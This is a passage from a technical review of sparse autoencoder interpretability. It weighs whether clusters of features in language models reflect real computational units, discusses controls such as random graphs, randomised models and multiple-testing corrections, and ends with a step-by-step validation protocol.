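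Groups became smaller as the dictionary grew, and a smaller share of features belonged to any group, though this share eventually levelled off. The method may account for some of the change. A limit of 200 features is about a quarter of the smallest dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest, so the cut-off may be stricter for larger dictionaries. Co-occurrence is also harder to measure in larger dictionaries. If 30 features are active on each token, an average pair fires together on about 1 token in 680 in a dictionary of 768 features, but on 1 in 2.8 million in a dictionary of 49,152. Clarke and colleagues used samples of about 2 million tokens. However, pairs that co-occur more often than chance predicts also became less common, so the cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

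### Two explanations for the shrinking groups

One explanation is that a group of features stands in for a single feature that the dictionary is too small to include. A small SAE might have features for "red" and "circle" that fire together on red circles, while a larger one has room for a "red circle" feature. Clarke and colleagues apply this explanation to a group of five features that together track a character's position in a web address. A larger SAE might have one feature per position, in which case we may learn nothing about the model from the combination of five features.

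The other explanation is that the model does represent colour and shape separately, but the larger dictionary hides this by splitting them into features for combinations of the two. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, all combinations are equally common, and the model represents each object as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector of equal length, at right angles to each other.

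| | Six features, one per colour or shape | Nine features, one per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on each object | 2 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.2 between a colour and a shape, otherwise 0 | 0 for every pair |
| Decoder cosine | 0 for every pair | 0.5 if they share a colour or shape, otherwise 0 |

The model is the same in both columns, but in the larger dictionary the co-occurrence links disappear and cosine links appear. Spectral clustering could sort the nine features into three groups by colour or by shape. Both groupings have the lowest possible normalised cut, 1.5, so the choice between them would be arbitrary even though colour and shape are both real.

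Both explanations predict that features that each stand for a whole combination will rarely fire together, so Clarke and colleagues' results fit either one. To decide between the explanations, we need to know which features in the large dictionary replace a given group in the small one.

### Swapping features between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a way to trace these replacements, which they call SAE stitching. They wanted to test whether SAEs find a complete list of basic features, and they used SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The method has three steps:

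1. For each feature in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine between its decoder direction and any in the smaller SAE.
2. If this is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), treat the feature as new and add it to the smaller SAE.
3. Otherwise, link it to all the features it resembles in the smaller SAE. Each connected component of these links then contains features from both SAEs, and the larger SAE's features replace the smaller SAE's.

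Of the 1,536 features in the larger SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-feature SAE. Adding these features to the smaller SAE improved reconstruction on average, so the smaller SAE was missing information, which clustering its features could not recover. One of the 657 fires on "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the nearest directions in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. When it is active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error rises by 0.589, about twice as much as the larger SAE's.

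The replacements in step 3 also improved reconstruction on average and usually left fewer features active. This is some evidence that a group in one dictionary can correspond to a different group in another. But good reconstruction doesn't show that the two groups have the same effect on the model's output. Some features in the larger SAE resembled several features in the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

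To break such features into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. The meta-SAE rebuilds each direction from about 4 of its 2,304 meta-features. The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, combines meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-features closely resemble the features of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 features, which supports the idea that features in large dictionaries combine simpler ones.

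All the features that use a given meta-feature also form a group. Unlike spectral clusters, these groups can overlap, so a feature for Einstein can belong with both scientists and Germans. The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a feature's meta-features and picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The four wrong options were random features, so knowing the general topic would often have been enough.

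The decomposition shows that many features aren't the smallest units, which makes groups seem more attractive, but it doesn't show that the model itself combines "scientist" and "German" to represent Einstein. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is right for every purpose. If so, a cluster found at only one size needs further evidence before we can call it a computational unit.

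### Do groups return when single features don't?

The most detailed evidence on seeds comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, using the same data but different seeds. They counted a feature as returning in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. Features returned in about 75% of runs on average. About half returned in at least 95% of runs, and 8% to 10% returned in at most 5%.

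The unstable features fire less often and tend to respond to spelling, such as words beginning with "Tro". Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable features harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features, which more than made up for the difference in how often they fire.

The unstable features changed between runs, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space. The main directions among the unstable features in one run described the unstable features in other runs almost as well. A synthetic experiment shows how this can happen, using 80 features spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 confined to one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the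 time.

Suppose one SAE covers a plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another uses 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest directions have a cosine of 0.5, so no feature returns if a match requires a cosine of at least 0.7. But both sets span the same plane, and either set can rebuild any point in it with at most two active features. If the model stores a concept in the plane, as it may do for weekdays, the group describes that concept better than any single feature does.

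A stable plane doesn't guarantee a stable cluster. The three features in each SAE have cosines of −0.5 with one another, so clustering by decoder cosine would not group them. The subspace that Gerasimov and colleagues measured is also far too large to be a single computational unit, and they don't claim that it is one. By their measure, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 450 to 500 of the model's 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable features. Their results support the idea that groups can recur even when their individual features don't, but they don't show this for small clusters.

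Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well feature clusters agree across seeds in a language model. Sun and colleagues repeated their clustering with different settings, but always with the same features. A simple test would be to cluster two dictionaries separately and compare how the matching features are grouped. This would leave out features without a match, for which groups might be most useful. To include them, a researcher could compare the subspaces the clusters span or the tokens they fire on.

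The result would also depend on how the SAEs were trained. In the SAEs above, exactly 64 features are active on each token. With an older design that penalises total activation instead, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but reconstruction was worse. Stability also varies by layer. With the first design and 16,384 features, 22% of features were unstable in layer 4 of GPT-2 and 3% in layer 10. If a cluster fails to return, the cause may be the training method or the layer rather than the clustering.

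It is still worth checking whether features recur, because this can reveal problems that feature labels don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, but their automatic descriptions could score highly.

### Does a matching feature have the same effect?

Two features can have similar decoder directions and still fire on different inputs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested whether this matters by ablating a feature, then separately ablating its match in an SAE trained from another seed. An ablation carried over if the squared difference between the two effects on the output was at most 25% of the squared size of the first effect. The SAEs were for the vision models DINOv2 and SigLIP, so the rate at which ablations carried over may be different for language models.

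This happened for 12% to 70% of matched pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. It never happened when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches. In another check, Li kept every decoder direction but shuffled what each feature responds to. All pairs still had a decoder cosine of 1, but none had matching effects.

The squared difference between two features' contributions at the ablated layer, divided by the squared size of the first contribution, is

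error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their decoder directions, ρ is the cosine of their activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With c = 0.95 and r = 1, the error is 0.20 if ρ is also 0.95, but 0.86 if ρ is 0.6. If c is only 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even when the features fire on exactly the same patches. A cosine of 0.7 is enough to count as a match in several of the studies above, so their matching rates probably overstate how many features have the same effect.

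The same problem could affect clusters. Clusters from two dictionaries might have very similar decoder directions but fire on different text and have different effects when ablated. Li also tried replacing one feature with up to eight from the other SAE, because a second SAE may split a feature into several. The same approach could test whether a cluster in one dictionary has the same effect as a group of features in another.

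### Many stable transcoder features are neurons

Much of what returns across transcoder seeds was already visible in the model's neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found many features that closely match a single MLP neuron in both what they respond to and what they add to the output. These "neuron features" are usually a small part of the dictionary but account for over half of all feature activations in late layers.

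Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from two seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Dictionary size | Features found with both seeds | Neuron features among them | Share of activations from features found with both seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of features found with both seeds. Even in the smallest dictionary, about 70% of activations came from features with no close match in the other run.

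A cluster of neuron features is nearly a cluster of neurons, so it should return with another seed, but a researcher could find much the same cluster without a transcoder. *ADAG* clusters neurons directly, so its results may apply more to transcoder features in late layers than the difference in method suggests. However, a neuron feature typically fires only about a third as often as its neuron, so clustering by co-occurrence could group the features differently from the neurons.

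Clusters of features without a matching neuron are more doubtful. In transcoders that allow a fixed number of active features, many of these features barely moved from their random starting directions during training. Clustering them by the directions they respond to could therefore produce groups that partly reflect the random starting values. In another type of transcoder, most of the features in use did move, and a substantial number without a matching neuron returned across seeds. Some of the unmatched features also seem meaningful. For example, transcoder features detected specific two-word phrases far better than neurons did.

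One group of features appeared in several dictionaries and had a clear causal role. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neuron features for these neurons in three public transcoders, and ablating their contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. This is good evidence that a group of transcoder features can correspond to a part of the model. However, the researchers found the group by starting from known neurons, so the result doesn't show that spectral clustering would have found it.

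### Agreement with a method that uses no dictionary

Another way to check a cluster is to look for the same structure without an SAE or transcoder. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, clustered 780,000 tokens in context using Pythia-14M, a very small language model. They made many small random changes to the model's weights and measured how the loss on each token varied with the changes in each attention head. This gave every token a list of numbers, called susceptibilities, one per head. Tokens that the model predicts for similar reasons should have similar lists.

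The researchers linked tokens with similar lists and searched for groups with low conductance, the share of a group's total link weight that leads outside it. Conductance is one of the two fractions in the normalised cut, but this search finds one group at a time and can leave tokens out. It found 510 clusters. The same symbol was in different clusters when it meant multiplication and when it marked italics, and "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster.

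For 259 of the 510 clusters, at least one SAE feature was unusually active on the cluster's tokens but not on tokens from a random selection of other clusters. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods use very different information. But these are clusters of tokens, and each match involves a single feature, so the result doesn't show that any cluster of features is real. The SAEs were also for a different model, Pythia-70M. Gordon and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the match rate, partly because several features usually fire on a token while their method assigns each token to at most one cluster.

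Both methods could also reflect the same patterns in the text. Many of the susceptibility clusters contain just one token in one context, such as the opening bracket of a function call, and an SAE could easily learn a feature for that. The clusters also held together when Gordon and colleagues measured susceptibilities in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but those models had learned from the same text collection. A more direct test would find all the features that match one susceptibility cluster and check whether spectral clustering groups them together.

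## Which controls can tell a real cluster from an artefact?

A cluster could appear in every dictionary and still be an artefact, because the same corpus and clustering method can produce the same mistake each time. To rule this out, researchers need to run exactly the same analysis on controls, which are comparison cases that lack the structure in question. The right control depends on the suspected source of the mistake.

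### Groups in random graphs

Clustering algorithms find groups even in graphs whose links are random. *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks* (Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2004) gives an example with 200 nodes, where each pair has a 2% chance of a link. If we divide the nodes at random into seven groups, each group should contain about 8 links. But the best division has about 36 links in each group, or 63% of all the links in the graph.

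Any particular division is very unlikely to capture that many links, but there are so many possible divisions that at least one usually does. The example uses modularity, which Leiden often maximises, but spectral clustering has the same problem. By a rough calculation, the division in the example has a normalised cut of 2.6, compared with 6.0 for a random division into seven groups.

For a random graph with S nodes and an average of c links per node, Guimerà and colleagues estimate the highest modularity as

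M ≈ (1 − 2/√S) × (2/c)^(2/3)

With 16,384 nodes, this gives a modularity of about 0.62 for 4 links per node and 0.13 for 40. A researcher who keeps only each feature's few strongest links should therefore expect high modularity even if the features have no real groups.

The control is to run the same clustering on random graphs in which each feature keeps its number of links, and compare the scores with those from the real graph. Keeping that number matters because the modularity expected by chance depends on how the links are distributed among the nodes, as *Partitioning and modularity of graphs with arbitrary degree distribution* shows.

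High-dimensional spaces can also make patterns in feature directions look meaningful when they are not. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that categories such as animals form flat-sided shapes (polytopes) in the space of a model's word vectors. They also relate hierarchies of concepts to directions at right angles. They checked this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English word meanings.

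*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) repeated the analysis with nonsense categories, one of which included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly". These categories produced the same geometry, as did animal categories when random vectors replaced the trained ones. Words for joy were also nearly at right angles to the direction for sadness, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

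The cosine of two random directions in n dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.02, so almost any two unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. The original analysis also rescaled the word vectors in a way that pushes them closer to right angles. With this many dimensions, a random point almost always lies outside the shape formed by a modest number of others, so nearly any set of categories forms polytopes.

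These results concern word vectors, not SAE features, but they show that two clusters of decoder directions at right angles to each other need no explanation, because unrelated directions would also be nearly perpendicular. A high cosine within a cluster does need one, since the highest cosine among 134 million random pairs in 2,304 dimensions would be only about 0.12.

### Choosing a null model

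A null model can be too easy to beat, as the shuffled labels were in the lobe study. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show how much the choice of null model can matter. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models and on copies of those models with random weights. For each SAE, they had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features, then use the descriptions to predict whether each feature fired on highlighted tokens. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores on this task overlapped between the trained and random versions.

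Heap and colleagues also ran a weaker control, in which each token received new random numbers every time it appeared. Features from this control scored close to chance. A researcher who used only this control might conclude that the trained model's high scores reflected something it had learned, but the random-weight copies, which had learned nothing, scored about as well.

Trained and random models don't always score alike. The gap between them was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores of a similar kind separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also found that features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens in every layer, while features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, and they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

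Randomised models have served as a control for single features, and they would also be useful for clusters. Features that each respond to one word would still form groups by co-occurrence, because "simmer" and "garlic" appear in the same recipes whatever the network does with them. Clustering the features of a randomised model would show how much of the grouping comes from the text alone. If the code lobe appeared there too, it would not be evidence of anything learned in training.

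Another null model takes less compute and preserves each feature's firing frequency, its layer and the topics on which it fires. We shuffle the blocks in which a feature fires only among blocks on the same topic, and compare features only with others from the same layer.

The two code features in the earlier example have a phi of 0.25 only because the corpus mixes code and prose. Shuffling only within code and within prose also gives an average phi of 0.25, so the observed value is not evidence of a link between the features. With 1,000 blocks, shuffling across the whole corpus gives an average of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.03, which would make 0.25 look like overwhelming evidence of a link.

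Stricter null models aren't always better. If the language model represents topics, comparing against a null model that preserves topics discounts part of the structure the researcher wanted to find. If the topics are so narrow that each contains a single block, shuffling within topics changes nothing and no cluster can pass. It is more informative to report several null models and state which explanation each one tests.

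### What the SAE builds in

The dictionary can also produce misleading structure. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts held at or near their random starting values. One version fixed every decoder direction, another fixed the directions to which features respond, and a third let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine with the starting direction at 0.8 or more.

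These baselines scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs. They reached 0.87 on interpretability (0.90 for trained SAEs), 0.69 on a test of whether single features track known concepts (0.72), and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model (0.72).

The third version can still learn quite a lot. Two directions that start at right angles can both move towards a third until the cosine between them is 0.36, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. This version's good scores are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than those of the versions with fixed parts.

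The version with fixed decoder directions is the most useful control for clusters. Any grouping of its features by decoder cosine is noise by construction, but individual features could still have convincing labels. Good scores for individual features therefore don't show that the similarities between their directions are meaningful.

Korznikov and colleagues also built synthetic data from 3,200 known directions, some of them active much more often than others. Four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most frequently active. Clustering such a dictionary couldn't recover a group of rare directions, because most of the group would be missing.

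SAE designs also differ in what they can represent. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that in two common designs, ReLU and JumpReLU, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. These designs work best when a flat boundary can separate each concept from the rest. A third design, TopK, allows a fixed number of active features on each input. It assumes that concepts differ in direction and each need the same number of dimensions.

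This can create a false link. For example, suppose two concepts never occur together, but the model represents them along the same direction, one with weak activation and the other with strong activation. A ReLU feature that fires on the weak concept must also fire on the strong one, because the stronger activation exceeds its threshold too. A second feature can fire on the strong concept alone. If the concepts are equally common, the two features have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5, and clustering may group them as if the concepts co-occurred.

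Training the same design with another seed would probably reproduce this link. A better check is to use an SAE with different assumptions. Hindupur and colleagues propose one, SpaDE, whose features respond to how close an activation is to a learned point. In their tests on a small language model and an image model, its features were more specific to single concepts and less correlated across concepts. However, a cluster that appears only with SpaDE could depend on SpaDE's assumptions.

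### Boundaries in a continuous range

Comparing a graph with random graphs can't rule out a continuum that the algorithm has cut into pieces, like the ring of six features. Guimerà and colleagues derive the highest modularity for nodes in a line or large ring, each linked to its z nearest neighbours on either side:

M ≈ 1 − √(2(z + 1)/S)

A ring of 1,000 features with 20 links each has a modularity of 0.85, while a random graph with the same number of nodes and links would have only about 0.20. The ring therefore scores far higher than the random graphs even though it has no natural boundaries.

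Comparing the average effects of two clusters has the same weakness. For example, ten features might lie on a scale from informal to formal writing, and ablating them one at a time might lower the log-odds of a contraction such as "don't" by 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and so on, down to 0.1. Cutting the scale in the middle gives two clusters with average effects of 0.8 and 0.3. This looks like a clear difference in function, even though the two features on either side of the cut differ by only 0.1, just like any other two neighbours.

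One control is to compare pairs of features that lie just across a cluster boundary from each other with equally similar pairs inside a single cluster. If the boundary is real, the pairs that straddle it should differ more in other respects. Repeating the clustering on resampled text also helps, because arbitrary boundaries often move. Some stay in place, though, because an algorithm that favours clusters of equal size tends to split a continuous line of features near its middle every time.

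Another option is not to divide the features into clusters. Bhalla and colleagues describe representing a concept by landmarks, which are points sampled along its shape. Joining nearby landmarks and filling in the triangles between them can recover the shape's overall form, such as a loop for the days of the week. Standard SAEs represent concepts by directions instead of points, so the method doesn't transfer directly, but it would suit a continuous concept better than a list of clusters.

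### Scoring clusters with the measure that made them

A test is circular if it only measures the similarity that the algorithm used to form the clusters. Suppose 200 features have scores that follow a single bell curve, with no groups, and we split them at the median. The average scores of the two halves then differ by about 1.6 standard deviations of the original curve. An ordinary t-test gives a t-value of around 19, and values above 2 usually count as significant.

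Testing the clusters on new text doesn't solve this problem. If the scores are a stable property of the features, the upper half will still score higher on the new text. This test can show that the similarities weren't specific to the first sample, but not that the features form separate groups.

Circularity can be hard to spot in a more complex analysis. One of Park and colleagues' plots shows mammal words scoring high on both the "animal" and "mammal" directions. A reader commenting on *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* points out that the analysis used these same words to calculate both directions, so the words would score high anyway. A fairer test would leave some words out of the calculation and plot only those.

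The best way to check a feature cluster is to test something that the similarity measure didn't use. If the clusters came from co-occurrence, their effect on the model's output is a reasonable test. If they came from attribution, estimated effects on the same prompts aren't independent evidence, so the researcher needs to measure the actual effects on new prompts.

### Testing many clusters

Suppose none of 20 clusters is real, and each has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With five values of k and three similarity measures, there are 300 tests, and about 15 should pass by chance. A paper that presents only the best few clusters could look convincing even if all of them were noise.

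One solution is to use a stricter threshold for each cluster. For 20 clusters, dividing 5% by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false pass below 5%. A cluster must then beat at least 399 random groups, since the probability of coming first out of 400 by chance is 0.25%. The same rule would require more than 16,000 random groups for each of the 814 clusters in *Anatomy of Post-Training*.

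Researchers can account for selecting the best clusters by repeating the selection on null data. If they report the best of 20 real clusters, the fair comparison is the best of 20 null clusters, not an average one. It usually takes less computation to choose a few promising clusters using half of the prompts and test only those on the other half.

### Are labels evidence?

A decoy test checks whether the examples in a group share something a reader can see. One such test used k-means to cluster token activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without an SAE. A language model was given two sets of 20 text snippets, one with the top examples from a single cluster and the other with one example from each of 20 other clusters. It identified the real cluster about 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For SAE features, the figure was about 79%.

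The comparison with SAE features isn't fair. With 64 clusters, the top 20 snippets for each cluster came from about 161,000 candidates, while the top 20 for an SAE feature came from only about 39 and so included many weak examples.

The 97% shows that the clusters are coherent, but the decoys were easy to reject. Many clusters consist largely of one token in similar contexts, and a judge could recognise such a set without knowing anything about the model. Separate clusters contained the word "in" after verbs, in medical text and at the start of sentences. Using these as decoys for each other would test whether the finer distinctions are real.

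Features can form coherent groups that lack the expected function, and models of biological data provide a clear example. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on Geneformer and scGPT, two transformers that model gene activity in single cells. He linked features that fire together and grouped them with the Leiden algorithm, not spectral clustering. This gave 141 modules in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT, many with clear themes such as the cell cycle or immune signalling.

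Kendiukhov found 446,000 links in Geneformer's first layer at a threshold of p < 0.001, where chance would produce about 10,600, so the links weren't just noise. Ablating single Geneformer features also had fairly specific effects. In a test of 50 features, ablating the median feature affected the genes in its annotation 2.4 times as much as other genes.

Kendiukhov then used data from cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Forty-eight of these genes encode transcription factors, proteins that control the activity of other genes. If Geneformer had learned which genes each factor controls, suppressing a factor should change the features for those genes in particular. This happened for only 3 of the 48. Training the SAE on cells from more tissues raised the number to 5, well short of the 30% he had set as the criterion for success.

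The test examined features rather than whole modules, and the database of known targets is incomplete, so the true rate could be higher. Still, the test shows that a model's features can form sensible, well-labelled modules even when the model has learned little about what controls what. Kendiukhov also warns that shared membership means little when 6 to 12 modules cover nearly all the features in a layer, because almost any feature will then share a module with many labelled ones.

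#### Agreement with outside labels

Researchers also compare clusters with external labels, such as document types, textbook chapters or supernodes made by people. Network scientists have long done the same, with mixed results. Hric, Darst and Fortunato (2014), in *Community detection in networks*, found that the groups from every popular algorithm they tested matched external labels poorly.

Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) explain in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* why a poor match between labels and detected groups doesn't show that the groups are wrong. The labels may be unrelated to the network's links, or the labels and the groups may describe different aspects of the network. The network may also have no groups, or the algorithm may have failed. We can't tell which of these is true from the match alone.

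Their main example is a karate club with 34 members that split into two factions. Many researchers treat the factions as the correct answer when they test algorithms. But under one standard statistical model, the best division into two groups separates the club's leaders from its followers. If the model adjusts for how many links each person has, its groups are closer to the factions. Both divisions are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on what the researcher wants to know. Feature graphs might also have two good divisions, one by subject and one that separates common features from rare ones.

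Peel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can recover the true groups from a network's links in every case, because processes with different true groups can produce exactly the same network. The same applies to an affinity matrix of features, so choosing between the possible groupings requires evidence from outside the matrix, such as the results of an intervention on the model.

A good match between clusters and known labels is also weaker evidence than it seems, because different sets of labels can fit the same network. In the friendship, work and advice networks of lawyers at one firm, several attributes were related to the links, including the office where each lawyer worked. Any of these could have passed as the "true" grouping if it had been the only one recorded. Peel and colleagues test whether labels are related to a network by measuring how well they describe it, then comparing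 that with the results for many random shuffles of the labels. They stress that a low p-value doesn't mean a strong relationship.

They offer a second method for cases where the labels and groups differ. It starts with the labels and gradually lets nodes move to groups that fit the links better. If the fit improves steadily, the labels and groups describe related structure, but if it stays flat and then jumps, the two are separate solutions. Applied to supernodes, this method could show whether an algorithm had refined the human groups or found a different structure.

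### A protocol for one cluster

Suppose spectral clustering of features from news articles, with k = 200, gives a cluster of 12 features that seem to fire inside quotations. The hypothesis is that the model uses them to track whether a quotation is open. The numbers below are invented.

1. **Fix the cluster.** Record its members, the corpus, the similarity measure and k before any intervention. Choosing this cluster for its interesting label does no harm as long as the later tests use new data.
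2. **State a prediction.** Ablating the cluster inside a quotation should lower the log-odds of a closing quotation mark by at least 1, but change the log-odds of a closing bracket inside brackets by less than 0.2. Amplifying it in ordinary text should make a closing quotation mark more likely.
3. **Intervene on new prompts.** Use fiction, interviews and French text, which has different quotation marks. Repeat the ablation without the strongest feature.
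4. **Compare with matched groups.** Draw 399 groups of 12 features from the same layer, with similar firing frequencies and the same total effect on closing quotation marks in news articles.
5. **Repeat the clustering.** Try k = 100 and k = 400, decoder cosine in place of co-occurrence, another seed and another SAE design.

On news articles, ablating the matched groups should have about the same effect as ablating the cluster, because the researcher chose them for that, so the comparison that matters is on the new prompts. If ablating the cluster lowers the log-odds by 1.8 there, while the matched groups average 0.6 and none exceeds 1.3, the cluster's effect carries over to new kinds of text better than the effects of similar features do. If the matched groups average 1.7, the cluster's effect carries over no better than theirs, and clustering has no advantage over matching.

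The members don't all have to stay together when k changes. With k = 400, the cluster might split into two groups of six, perhaps one for direct speech and one for titles. Only 30 of the original 66 pairs (45%) would then share a cluster, but if the clusters were equal in size, only about 0.25% of random pairs would. The researcher could ablate each half separately to see whether the split reflects a difference in function.

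After training an SAE with another seed or design, the researcher should look for the group of features that fires on the same tokens and repeat the interventions on it, since similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar effects.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Closing brackets change as much as quotation marks | a broader punctuation group, or general disruption |
| The effect vanishes without the strongest feature | one feature does the work |
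| The effect appears only in news articles | the cluster reflects the corpus |
| Matched groups do equally well on new prompts | the grouping adds nothing |
| The members scatter at both other values of k | the boundaries are arbitrary |
| No group in the other dictionaries has the same effect | the cluster depends on the dictionary |

Some of these results are stronger evidence against the cluster than others. If matched groups do equally well, or one feature accounts for the whole effect, there is little reason to call the cluster a computational unit. Failure to replicate in another dictionary is harder to interpret, because many features don't reappear even when the model is the same. Disagreement with decoder cosine matters least, since features can work together without pointing in similar directions. If ablation has no effect, the model may have another mechanism for tracking quotations,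 so the researcher should check whether amplifying the cluster has an effect before rejecting it.

If a researcher drops features or changes k after a cluster fails, the adjusted cluster is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on new prompts.
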